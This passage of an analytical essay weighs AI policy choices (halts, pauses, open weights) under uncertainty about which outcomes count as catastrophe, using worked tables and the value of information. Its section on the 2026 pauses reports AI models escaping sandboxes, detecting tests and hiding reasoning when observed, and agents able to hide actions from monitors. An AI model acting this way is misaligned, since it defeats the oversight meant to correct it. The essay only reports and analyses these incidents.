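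DiGiovanni answers that unawareness comes in degrees. We understand how food affects the body, and people have long eaten sandwiches safely, so no reasonable way of filling in the details would reverse the choice. Dickens responds that whatever we are unaware of lies outside our models by definition, so nobody can measure how much of it there is, even for a sandwich. He is right that we can't measure this, but track records are still evidence, and we have a long one for eating sandwiches and none for civilisations living through the arrival of superintelligence.

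If the difference is one of degree, there should be a point at which choices stop being justified. Jim Buhler, who finds the argument plausible on the whole, looks for that point by imagining a series of cases. The first is a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, and anyone sure that extinction is bad can easily choose not to press it. The second is stopping a hostile superintelligence that would probably kill everyone. This choice is slightly less clear, since humanity might survive the attack, learn from it and become safer. The series continues through nuclear wars of decreasing severity to persuading the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Buhler expects preferences to stop being justified before the series reaches realistic cases, but he can't say where, and he thinks this leaves the empirical premise open to challenge.

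A policy's place in the series depends on how many steps separate the action from the outcome. Refusing to build a machine known to be lethal is close to the button. Campaigning for a treaty is much further along, because the treaty may not pass, may be badly enforced and may provoke secret projects. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore most persuasive for political interventions such as the long halt and the pause.

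### Acting on a best guess

Dickens acts on the option with the highest expected value according to his best guess, even without a formal justification for it. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true years before anyone proves it, and people revised their beliefs sensibly before Bayes' theorem. He sees predictability as a continuum that runs from dice through elections and wars to the distant future. Forecasters give useful probabilities for wars without having thought of everything that might happen, and he sees no point on the continuum where forecasts must stop being useful.

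DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters do well on geopolitical questions. But those questions involve familiar human motives, and nobody has checked any forecasts about life after superintelligence. He also notes that when people with excellent forecasting records estimate the risk from AI, their answers differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but it is weaker evidence that no estimate is better than another.

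DiGiovanni and Dickens also disagree about an example involving AI. DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't tell whether campaigning for a pause makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Part of her evidence is an open letter calling for a pause, published by the Future of Life Institute, which has nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number rose to 40,000, she would have slightly more evidence in favour of campaigning. DiGiovanni thinks this person should still have no idea. Dickens thinks she has learned something and should lean slightly towards the pause. If she keeps wavering, he thinks it is because she hasn't finished thinking, and each new thought moves her more than 6,000 signatures do.

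Ben West takes a related view in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026). When a new argument changes his mind, he often already had all the relevant facts but had not combined them. He therefore treats his estimates as interim results from a mind with limited computing power. On this view, a best guess is provisional, like the result of a calculation stopped early, and using it when time runs out is not arbitrary. DiGiovanni could answer that if the sign of the result has flipped at every stage so far, the current result is a poor guide to the final one.

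Some people would reject the argument at an earlier step because they think credences must be precise. One commenter does so, citing the philosopher Adam Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. People often defend this view with the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own standards. Gustafsson has used it to argue against incomplete preferences, and the worked table allows one.

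Suppose a government with the range of 0.2 to 0.6 plans a long halt together with interpretability research. Open release is incomparable with that package, so maximality permits a switch to open release. Open release is also incomparable with the halt alone, so maximality permits a second switch, to the halt alone. The government has then given up the research and is 1 point worse off under every definition than if it had kept its original plan.

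A defender of imprecise credences can say that the government should remember what it gave up and refuse the second switch. The money-pump argument assumes that past choices don't matter, so people should make each decision as if it were their first. People who reject this assumption can keep imprecise credences, but they need a plan, and a government that loses office halfway through the trades may not pass its plan on.

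Other commenters offer a wager, arguing that a person may as well do whatever has the highest expected value by her best guess. If DiGiovanni is wrong, that is what she should do, and if he is right, impartial reasons favour nothing else over it. But if he is right, loyalty, honesty or concern for people nearby might still give her reason to do something different. She would then need another decision rule to balance those reasons against what her best guess would recommend if he were wrong.

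### Doubt about the rule itself

A person can be unsure about decision rules just as she can be unsure about definitions. With equal weights, maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the long halt, minimax regret selects the pause, and maximin selects interpretability research. If she has some credence in each rule, she could use a second rule to combine their results. But she may also be unsure which second rule is right, and would then need a third to choose among the candidates. This regress seems to have no end, so she might never learn what she ought to do.

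The economist Philip Trammell argues that, under certain conditions, the scores at successive levels converge, so the regress has a definite result even though it never ends. As a simplified example, suppose a government gives the three definitions equal weight and is evenly split between two rules. One rule averages an option's scores. The other is more cautious and takes the midpoint between the average and the worst score.

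The long halt scores 2 under the averaging rule and −2 under the cautious rule. To combine these scores, the government applies both rules to them, and gets 0 by averaging and −1 by the cautious rule. Another round gives −0.5 and −0.75. Each round shrinks the gap to a quarter of its size, and both numbers approach −0.67.

| Option | Averaging rule | Cautious rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | 2.00 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
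| Pause with an end date | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Open release | 1.00 | −1.50 | −0.67 |
| Interpretability research | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No action | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Interpretability research wins in the limit, although the averaging rule ranks it below the halt and the pause.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. If the cautious rule were maximin, it would score the long halt at −6 at every level, while the average would fall from 2 to −2, −4, −5 and on toward −6. The average would still approach −6 if the government had only a tiny credence in maximin, much as a view with enormous stakes can dominate an expected value.

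The method also needs every rule to produce scores on a common scale. Maximality and E-admissibility only produce a list of permitted options, so the method can't include them or help someone who is torn between them. Finally, the method needs an exact credence in each rule. In the example, the long halt wins if the government's credence in the cautious rule is below about 7%, the pause wins from there up to a third, and interpretability research wins above that. A government that can't narrow its weight on curtailed potential beyond a range of 0.2 to 0.6 will probably find this credence just as hard to specify.

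## Reversibility and the value of keeping options open

A government that can't settle on exact weights or a decision rule may be able to put off part of the choice. Delay makes most sense when acting now would be hard to undo and the government may learn something useful in the meantime. The extra value a choice has because it keeps later choices open is called its *option value*.

### The irreversibility effect

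Economists first worked out the value of keeping options open in environmental planning. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a planner could preserve or develop. If she preserves it today, she can still develop it later, but if she develops it, she can't restore it. Claude Henry studied irreversible investments the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that a planner who replaces each unknown with its average, as if she would never learn more, will choose the irreversible option too often. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

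The worked table contains a similar choice, because a company that has published a model's weights can't get them back. Suppose the company could wait until it knew which definition of catastrophe was right, and that finding out cost nothing except the delay. Let $v_i$ be the value of open release under definition $i$, $p_i$ the definition's weight, and $c$ the cost of the delay in points. Releasing now and waiting are worth

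$$N=\sum_i p_i v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad W=\sum_i p_i\max(v_i,0)-c$$

With equal weights, releasing now is worth (−4 + 2 + 5)/3, or 1.00. A company that waits will release the weights unless the extinction definition turns out to be right, which is worth (0 + 2 + 5)/3, or 2.33, minus the cost of delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than 1.33 points. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

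$$W-N=\sum_i p_i\max(-v_i,0)-c$$

The sum contains only the harm that the company avoids by waiting, because the company gets the gains either way. If open release were worth 10 points under the curtailed-potential definition instead of 5, releasing now would score 2.67, but the company should still accept any delay that loses less than 1.33 points.

This comparison can settle whether to wait even for someone with imprecise credences. Suppose the weight on curtailed potential is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the other two definitions share the rest equally. The extinction definition then has a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and the harm avoided is between 0.8 and 1.6 points. If the loss from delay is less than 0.8 points, waiting beats releasing now at every weight in the range, so maximality rules out releasing now.

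Delay may reduce the benefits by a percentage instead of a fixed number of points. With equal weights, waiting is then better as long as the delay removes less than 57% of what a later release would achieve.

Waiting has option value only if the company learns something in the meantime and could not have undone the release. A company that learned nothing would lose time and then face the same choice. A company that could recall the weights could release them now and recall them if the extinction definition proved right, limiting the harm to what happened before the recall.

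### Keeping the ability to choose well

Bostrom applies the idea to humanity as a whole in his 2013 paper. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers to grant any wish for humanity's future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would risk choosing a future that looked best but turned out to be dismally flawed. He thinks our understanding of value may be badly confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, we have a strong reason to preserve our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it.

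Preserving that ability takes more than survival. Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state with much better judgement and knowledge, a greater ability to cooperate worldwide, and more technology and resources. He adds that people's values must not be corrupted on the way. Better judgement helps people predict the results of each option, cooperation and technology give them more options, and uncorrupted values make them want to choose well.

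Nick Bostrom argues that gaining some technologies before people can coordinate might doom any civilisation, so he doesn't conclude that humanity should acquire every technology as fast as possible. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", he compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an easily made technology that does enormous damage and has no effective defence. People can't put a ball back, so inventing something can be as irreversible as any policy. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they hadn't required fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make.

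Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) turns the same concern into a sequence of steps. Humanity would first reach what Ord calls *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time working out what kind of future is best, a period he calls the *long reflection*, before committing to one. People could act before they finished this reflection, but they would need enough confidence in their broad aims before each step that might permanently set the future's course.

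The long reflection would probably require some way to stop people from taking irreversible steps early. For example, one group might want to settle other star systems while everyone else was still deliberating. A ban would have to bind every country and company capable of doing so, and the power to enforce it could resemble the authority in MacAskill and Assadi's *Strong World Government*. Creating that power might itself be hard to reverse, even though the long reflection is meant to keep options open.

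*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes more limited ways to delay lock-in. International agreements on AI regulation or limits on computing power could postpone AGI and give people more time to deliberate. A temporary ban on acquiring or settling territory in space could prevent an early division of its resources. Major treaties could also contain reauthorisation clauses, so that they lapse unless governments renew them. MacAskill and Assadi particularly want such clauses in agreements on space and on the rights of digital beings, where the first people to write the rules will know least about the subject.

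A treaty with a reauthorisation clause lapses unless it is renewed, so the people who want to keep it must assemble a majority or persuade every signatory. Under an ordinary treaty, that task falls to the people who want to end it. The pause in the worked table has such a clause, which is partly why it does less harm than the long halt under the curtailed-potential definition. The clause also makes it easier for a few governments to end a ban that is still preventing extinction.

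### Reversible by whose definition?

Someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe will regard a halt in AI development as reversible. Governments can lift a halt, but nobody can undo the release of a system that kills everyone. Someone who counts permanent stagnation and tyranny has to ask whether the governments would really lift it. Inspectors and ministries would gain powers that they might not want to give up. Halting development might also outlast the chance to resume it, if civilisation collapsed in the meantime and never recovered. (Bostrom thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse owes an explanation of why people would not rebuild.)

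Suppose the long halt's score of −6 under the curtailed-potential definition is its effect if nobody ever lifts it, and that lifting it restores the baseline. Governments impose the halt, later learn which definition is right, and try to lift the halt if it is curtailed potential. Let $e$ be the chance that they fail. With equal weights, the halt is worth

$$\frac{8+4-6e}{3}=4-2e$$

A halt that governments can certainly lift is worth 4.00, twice as much as a permanent one. For someone who gives curtailed potential a weight of 0.5 and the other two definitions 0.25 each, a halt is worth $3-3e$, where $e$ is the chance that governments cannot lift it. Releasing model weights scores 2.00 for this person, who should therefore prefer the halt only if $e$ is below a third.

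The harm from a temporary halt also depends on whose losses count. From an impersonal perspective, Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief", because a civilisation would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources available to it. His later work on when to launch superintelligence considers only people now alive. Most of them would die during a fifty-year halt, so for them it would be irreversible even if governments lifted it on schedule.

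Published weights are a clearer case. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it, correct it or switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and pass the result on, and the company can't delete those copies. Theft has the same effect. The copies may become less dangerous as better defences and newer models appear.

Holding weights back usually leaves the option of publishing them later. But open release also protects against permanent control by one ruler or AI system, and if someone takes control during the delay, publishing them afterwards may achieve nothing. Waiting can therefore be the irreversible choice for a person who fears that outcome most. Climate economists face a similar problem, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and money sunk into cutting emissions is hard to recover.

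### If later choosers are unwise

An option is worth little if the people who inherit it will use it badly. They may be selfish or mistaken, or few of them may care about choosing well. They might shut out moral arguments, as the immortal dictator could. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests they might also irreversibly commit their resources to their present purposes.

The objection is especially serious for suffering-focused views. A civilisation full of misery would probably exist because its rulers didn't mind the misery, so the people who wanted to end or shrink it would not be in charge. This weakens the argument that preventing extinction leaves later generations free to make that choice.

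How much the objection matters depends on what unwise decision-makers do. Let $w$ be the probability that the people who eventually decide whether to publish the weights will publish them exactly when the right definition favours publication. The next table gives the value of waiting, with equal weight on each definition and ignoring losses from delay.

| What unwise choosers do | Value of waiting | Waiting beats releasing now if |
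|---|---|---|
| Publish whatever they have learned | 1.00 + 1.33w | w is above 0 |
| Never publish | 2.33w | w is above 43% |
| Publish only when it does harm | 3.67w − 1.33 | w is above 64% |

Careless successors only reduce the gain from waiting, but hostile ones can make waiting worse than acting now.

A cautious minority also may not control whether the option stays open. Suppose several companies have equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance of publishing before anyone learns which definition is right. A release by one has the same effects as a release by all. If a careful company has five such rivals, the chance that none publishes is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The company's expected gain from waiting then falls from 1.33 points to 0.79, and with ten rivals it falls to 0.47.

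One reply is that the objection also applies to people deciding today. Those who would publish weights or impose a halt now are under commercial and political pressure, and they probably know less than their successors will. Someone who prefers to act now has to expect later decision-makers to be so much worse that it outweighs what they will have learned. That may be true if a dictatorship is approaching, but it is much less obvious if the same companies and governments will be deciding a few years from now.

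Another reply follows from Bostrom's condition that people's values must not become corrupted. If future people would choose badly, humanity has already lost part of what he wants to preserve. His argument then gives a reason to prevent tyranny and disempowerment as well as extinction. This answers the objection, but someone who expects corrupted values can no longer use option value as a separate reason for preventing extinction.

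People can also try to make the later choosers wiser. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests spreading power so that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern AGI, and encouraging wide moral discussion before any lock-in, perhaps with help from AI systems that can produce new ethical arguments. It also recommends putting responsible and humble people in charge of designing whatever becomes permanent. In the table of later choosers, raising $w$ by ten percentage points adds between 0.13 and 0.37 points to the value of waiting. A minority with good values might bargain for more than its share if others care less about the distant future than it does. But nobody has shown how to make powerful people wiser, and any committee choosing humble people for power would need to be wise itself.

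### Asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and OpenAI. The letter warns that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development.

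The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask for a slowdown. They also wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down don't exist yet. In the worked table, suppose governments could impose the long halt after learning that the extinction or disempowerment definition was right, and that it would work as well then as now. That power would be worth (8 + 4 + 0)/3, or 4.00, compared with 2.00 for starting a permanent halt today. Even if building the inspection system added 3 points of curtailed-potential risk, it would still be worth 3.00.

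The tools might not be ready in time, though, and a halt that begins after a dangerous system exists may achieve much less. This gives people who want a slowdown now a reason not to settle for the option to halt later.

### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez says that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test its new model, Astra, which was extremely good at hacking.

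The extra time did not settle whether Astra was safe. According to Rodriguez, the model detected testing about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell if it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If this account is right, the company kept its options open and then decided without the most important information. The pause still had value if it improved security, and OpenAI can restrict a model it runs as a service, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights.

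OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to an announcement later that month, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

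This pause fits the economists' model better than the August one, because OpenAI learned something that changed what it did next. But the lesson was about software, so it did not make choosing between definitions any easier. Outsiders also had to take some of the result on trust. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

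Anthropic went further in November. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company says no incident prompted the delay. It wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Preventing theft of the weights preserves options because a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

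A company that delays loses ground to its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same pressure shows in Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, although Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. OpenAI has likewise said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

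An American AI slowdown may set the country as a whole back less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These are rough estimates, and the gap would matter less if the slowdown lasted for years.

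### How long to wait

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the risk won't become very small without many years of slowdown. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

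Lifland's plan depends on the American pause being reversible, so that the US wouldn't lose its whole lead if negotiations failed. Amodei worries more about losing that lead, which he may see as a permanent loss. They also disagree about the facts, because Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also reports the company's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Someone who counts disempowerment as a catastrophe has good reason to share that preference.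 Under the curtailed-potential definition, a limit that nobody ever raised could be the catastrophe, so it matters who decides when to raise it and on what evidence.

The July letter asked for government action, but 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the midterm elections, describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing the frontier and to any binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will hold at least 250 and 56 seats, so they would need many Republican votes. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, sees signs that narrower measures could win that much support, including mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for AI systems. A kill switch would let a company or government shut down a model running on computers it controlled, but not copies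 that other people had downloaded.

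## What it is worth to settle the definition first

A pause buys time, and people could spend some of it working out which definition of catastrophe is right. How much they should spend depends on how likely the answer is to change what they do. In the 1960s the decision theorists Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed ways to put a number on this, called the *value of information*. It is the expected value of the choice a person will make after an inquiry, minus the expected value of the choice she would make now. If the inquiry could give several answers $I_j$, its value is

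$$V=\sum_j P(I_j)\,\max_A EC(A\mid I_j)\;-\;\max_A EC(A)$$

where $EC(A\mid I_j)$ is the expected choiceworthiness of option $A$ once she has adjusted her weights to answer $I_j$.

*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the formula with an ice-cream seller who can reserve a beach stall for $10. He would take in $50 there on a sunny day and nothing on a rainy one, and he thinks sun and rain are equally likely. If he reserves the stall without a forecast, he makes $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, he would reserve it only for a sunny day and make $20 on average, so the forecast is worth $5 to him. A forecast that is right 90% of the time is worth $2.50, and one that would not change his decision is worth nothing.

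MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same reasoning to *moral information*, meaning anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument or an experience. They imagine the head of a foundation choosing between malaria nets and campaigns to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, but if she is wrong, the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the nets. Given these beliefs, she should spend her $10 million on the nets, but she should be willing to pay up to another $3.7 million to know for certain whether freeing hens has value. Reading the philosophical literature is worth $2.3 million to her if it would give her the right answer 90% of the time, and about $300,000 if it would do so 75% of the time. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund the nets whatever she read.

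### Pricing the question

In the worked table with equal weights, the best choice now is the long halt, which scores 2.00 points. A government that knew the right definition would choose the halt under the extinction and disempowerment definitions and open release under curtailed potential, for an average of (8 + 4 + 5)/3, or 5.67 points. Knowing the definition first is therefore worth the difference, 3.67 points, which is nearly twice as much as the best intervention.

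All 3.67 points come from learning whether the curtailed-potential definition is right. Once a government has ruled that definition out, learning which of the other two is right adds nothing, because the long halt is best under both.

The order of the questions matters too. Suppose the government first asks whether permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe if people survive it. If the answer is no, the extinction definition is right and the halt is worth 8. If the answer is yes, the other two definitions are equally likely, and open release leads with 3.5. The answer is worth

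$$\tfrac13(8)+\tfrac23(3.5)-2=3.00$$

Asking next whether permanent stagnation counts would add the remaining 0.67. Asking about stagnation first gives the whole 3.67 at once.

No inquiry into values will be certain. Suppose one can report whether the curtailed-potential definition is right, and that its report is correct with probability $r$ either way. If $r$ is 70%, a report in favour raises the definition's weight from 33% to 54%, and the government chooses open release, worth 2.23. A report against lowers the weight to 18%, and the government chooses the halt, worth 3.88. The first report has a 43% chance, so the inquiry is worth

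$$0.433\times2.23+0.567\times3.88-2=1.17$$

The next table does the same for other reliabilities. The last column gives the largest share of an intervention's effect that the government could lose by waiting for the report and still benefit overall.

| Chance the report is right | Value of the inquiry | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 14% |
| 70% | 1.17 | 37% |
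| 80% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.83 | 59% |
| 100% | 3.67 | 65% |

A report that is less than about 55% reliable never changes the choice, so it has no value. If the report is 70% reliable, how long the government can wait for it depends on how fast the interventions lose their effect. If they lose 5% of their remaining effect each year, the government can wait up to nine years. If they lose 20% a year, it can wait two years, and if they lose half, about eight months.

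The value of an inquiry also depends on the starting weights. If the other two definitions share the remaining weight equally, an inquiry that is 70% reliable is useful only to someone whose weight on curtailed potential lies between about 20% and 61%. Outside that range, neither report would change her choice, so an inquiry of that reliability was worthless to the head of the foundation, who started at 1%.

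### What could count as evidence

The 70% in the example is much harder to estimate than it looks, because nobody can check a moral inquiry the way they can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests using one's own record: how many months one has studied, how often that changed one's mind, and how much better the later decisions seemed. People without such a record can use other people's.

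The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that a change of mind may show only that someone was too easily impressed by the latest argument. The book accepts that this happens, but replies that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

Arguments are the most direct evidence about a definition. Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone has persuaded many readers to treat extinction differently from other disasters. Asking those readers about a permanent tyranny tests whether they care about extinction itself or about the lost future. For a foundation bound by its charter, a few weeks reading the founders' letters may be more useful than years of philosophy, because the definition depends on what the founders meant.

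People who deliberate hear opposing arguments and question one another, which can expose considerations that none of them would have thought of alone. But they also hear the same speakers and influence one another, so they may make the same mistakes. Three independent inquiries that are each right 70% of the time give a majority verdict that is right 78% of the time, and are worth 1.87 points in the worked table. If the three always make the same mistakes, they are worth 1.17 points, the same as a single inquiry.

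AI-assisted moral reflection has a severe form of this weakness. An AI system can produce objections to each definition in minutes, which speeds up inquiry and may improve it. But copies of one model don't provide independent opinions, and the company that trained it may have a commercial interest in the answer. Using models from rival developers and asking people to judge the arguments without knowing their source would help with both problems, but it would not show how reliable the final judgement was.

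An inquiry may also be more prone to one kind of error than the other. One that accepts the curtailed-potential definition only 50% of the time when the definition is right, but rejects it 90% of the time when it is wrong, is worth 1.37 points. With the two rates swapped, the inquiry is worth 0.97 points. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord do not settle which kind of mistake philosophical argument is more likely to lead to.

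### What survey answers measure

Surveys could supply evidence about values, but the best-known ones on AI risk mostly ask for probabilities, and the answers depend on which outcomes the question covers. A forecaster who accepted the baseline of the worked table would answer 12% if asked about extinction, 20% if asked about disempowerment and 30% if asked about curtailed potential. Two surveys could therefore report very different risks even if their respondents held the same beliefs.

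In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. They asked other respondents for the probability that people's inability to control AI systems would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%, although this is only one way AI could cause it. The word "similarly" also leaves respondents to decide which kinds of disempowerment are bad enough to count, so each answer combines a forecast with a judgement about values.

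In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of Grace's main question. They added that respondents should assume companies develop AI "largely unimpeded", and offered seven probability ranges as answers. The median answer before the event was 40–60%. The added assumption may have raised the estimates, but the study can't isolate its effect, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

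Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on the wording. Kestin and Soares also asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", quoting a well-known 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93% of their respondents agreed, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. In the Harvard audience, however, familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates before the talk.

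Two older surveys show the problems with using the broadest definition in a question. One asked AI safety researchers how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been". Its designer would have counted a loss of 10%, while one reader thought most people would take the phrase to mean a loss of about 90%. No respondent had reported confusion, and the designer later said that a number would have been better. The other survey asked about any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented, which covered using too much AI as well as too little. A critic pointed out that nobody could use the answers to decide whether to shut down AI research or fund more of it. The survey's designers agreed, and said they had wanted to learn which dangers researchers expected, not what to do about them.

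A survey meant to inform weights would have to ask about probability and severity separately. It could ask how likely each outcome is, then how bad permanent stagnation would be compared with extinction, with the share of value lost given as a number.

### Where strategy debates diverge

If people disagree about AI policy mainly because they expect different things from AI, settling the definition will not end the argument. Zvi, in *The Three AI Pills*, claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together writers who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade and writers who expect gradual change like that from earlier technologies. Someone who thinks every risk in the worked table is a tenth as large, and every intervention a tenth as effective,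 would still rank the interventions in the same order. But knowing the right definition would be worth only 0.37 points to her, so she has less reason to study it.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) lists four things that leading experts disagree about: how fast AI will progress, whether that speed is desirable, how risky adoption will be, and what governments should do. The second is partly a question of values, and the answer to the fourth depends on the other three.

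Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, propose a goal that the opposing sides might share. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make building that way of life possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of their paper under the same title, describes a debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Yuan argues that this debate obscures the question of how humanity can keep the power to direct its own future. The United States and China are rivals, but both want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination.

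Keeping human control over the future is a plausible goal for a treaty, but adopting it also means choosing a definition of catastrophe. That goal closely matches the disempowerment definition, which favours the long halt in the worked table. Two governments could each keep their self-determination and still run permanent tyrannies, or agree on a ban that left both countries stagnant forever. A treaty based on this goal would leave out the main concern of people who count those outcomes as catastrophes.

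RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* proposes moving past "definitional disagreements" to consider real-world implications. That works when the definitions recommend the same policy, but not when a policy that helps under one definition does harm under another. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, considers a disagreement about values within American strategy. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but they also have duties to prevent grave harm to anyone. She argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should weigh national advantage only within that limit. The definition of catastrophe matters more under such a rule, because it determines which strategies leaders may consider.

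### When inquiry does harm

For a single person with exact weights, free information never lowers the expected value of her choice, since she can always ignore it. A group has no such guarantee. Suppose two ministers each give curtailed potential a weight of 0.39 and divide the rest equally, so both prefer the pause. After a long debate, one lowers that weight to 0.30 and now wants the long halt, while the other raises it to 0.50 and wants open release. Each may have learned something, but they no longer agree on a policy.

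Something like this happened at a Harvard event. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regards superintelligence as an extinction threat, gave a 13-minute talk, Kestin raised counterarguments in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. Among those who knew little beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Afterwards, people with less prior knowledge tended to give higher estimates, which had not been true before. Average confidence also rose.

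Ten experts are too few to show a trend, and attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The questions were also about the size of the risk, so the result is only weak evidence of how a debate over definitions would go.

A person with imprecise credences, whose weights are ranges rather than single numbers, can have reason to avoid free information even when she is deciding alone. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, an EA Forum post, mentions this possibility and its usual cause, *dilation*, in which learning something widens the range.

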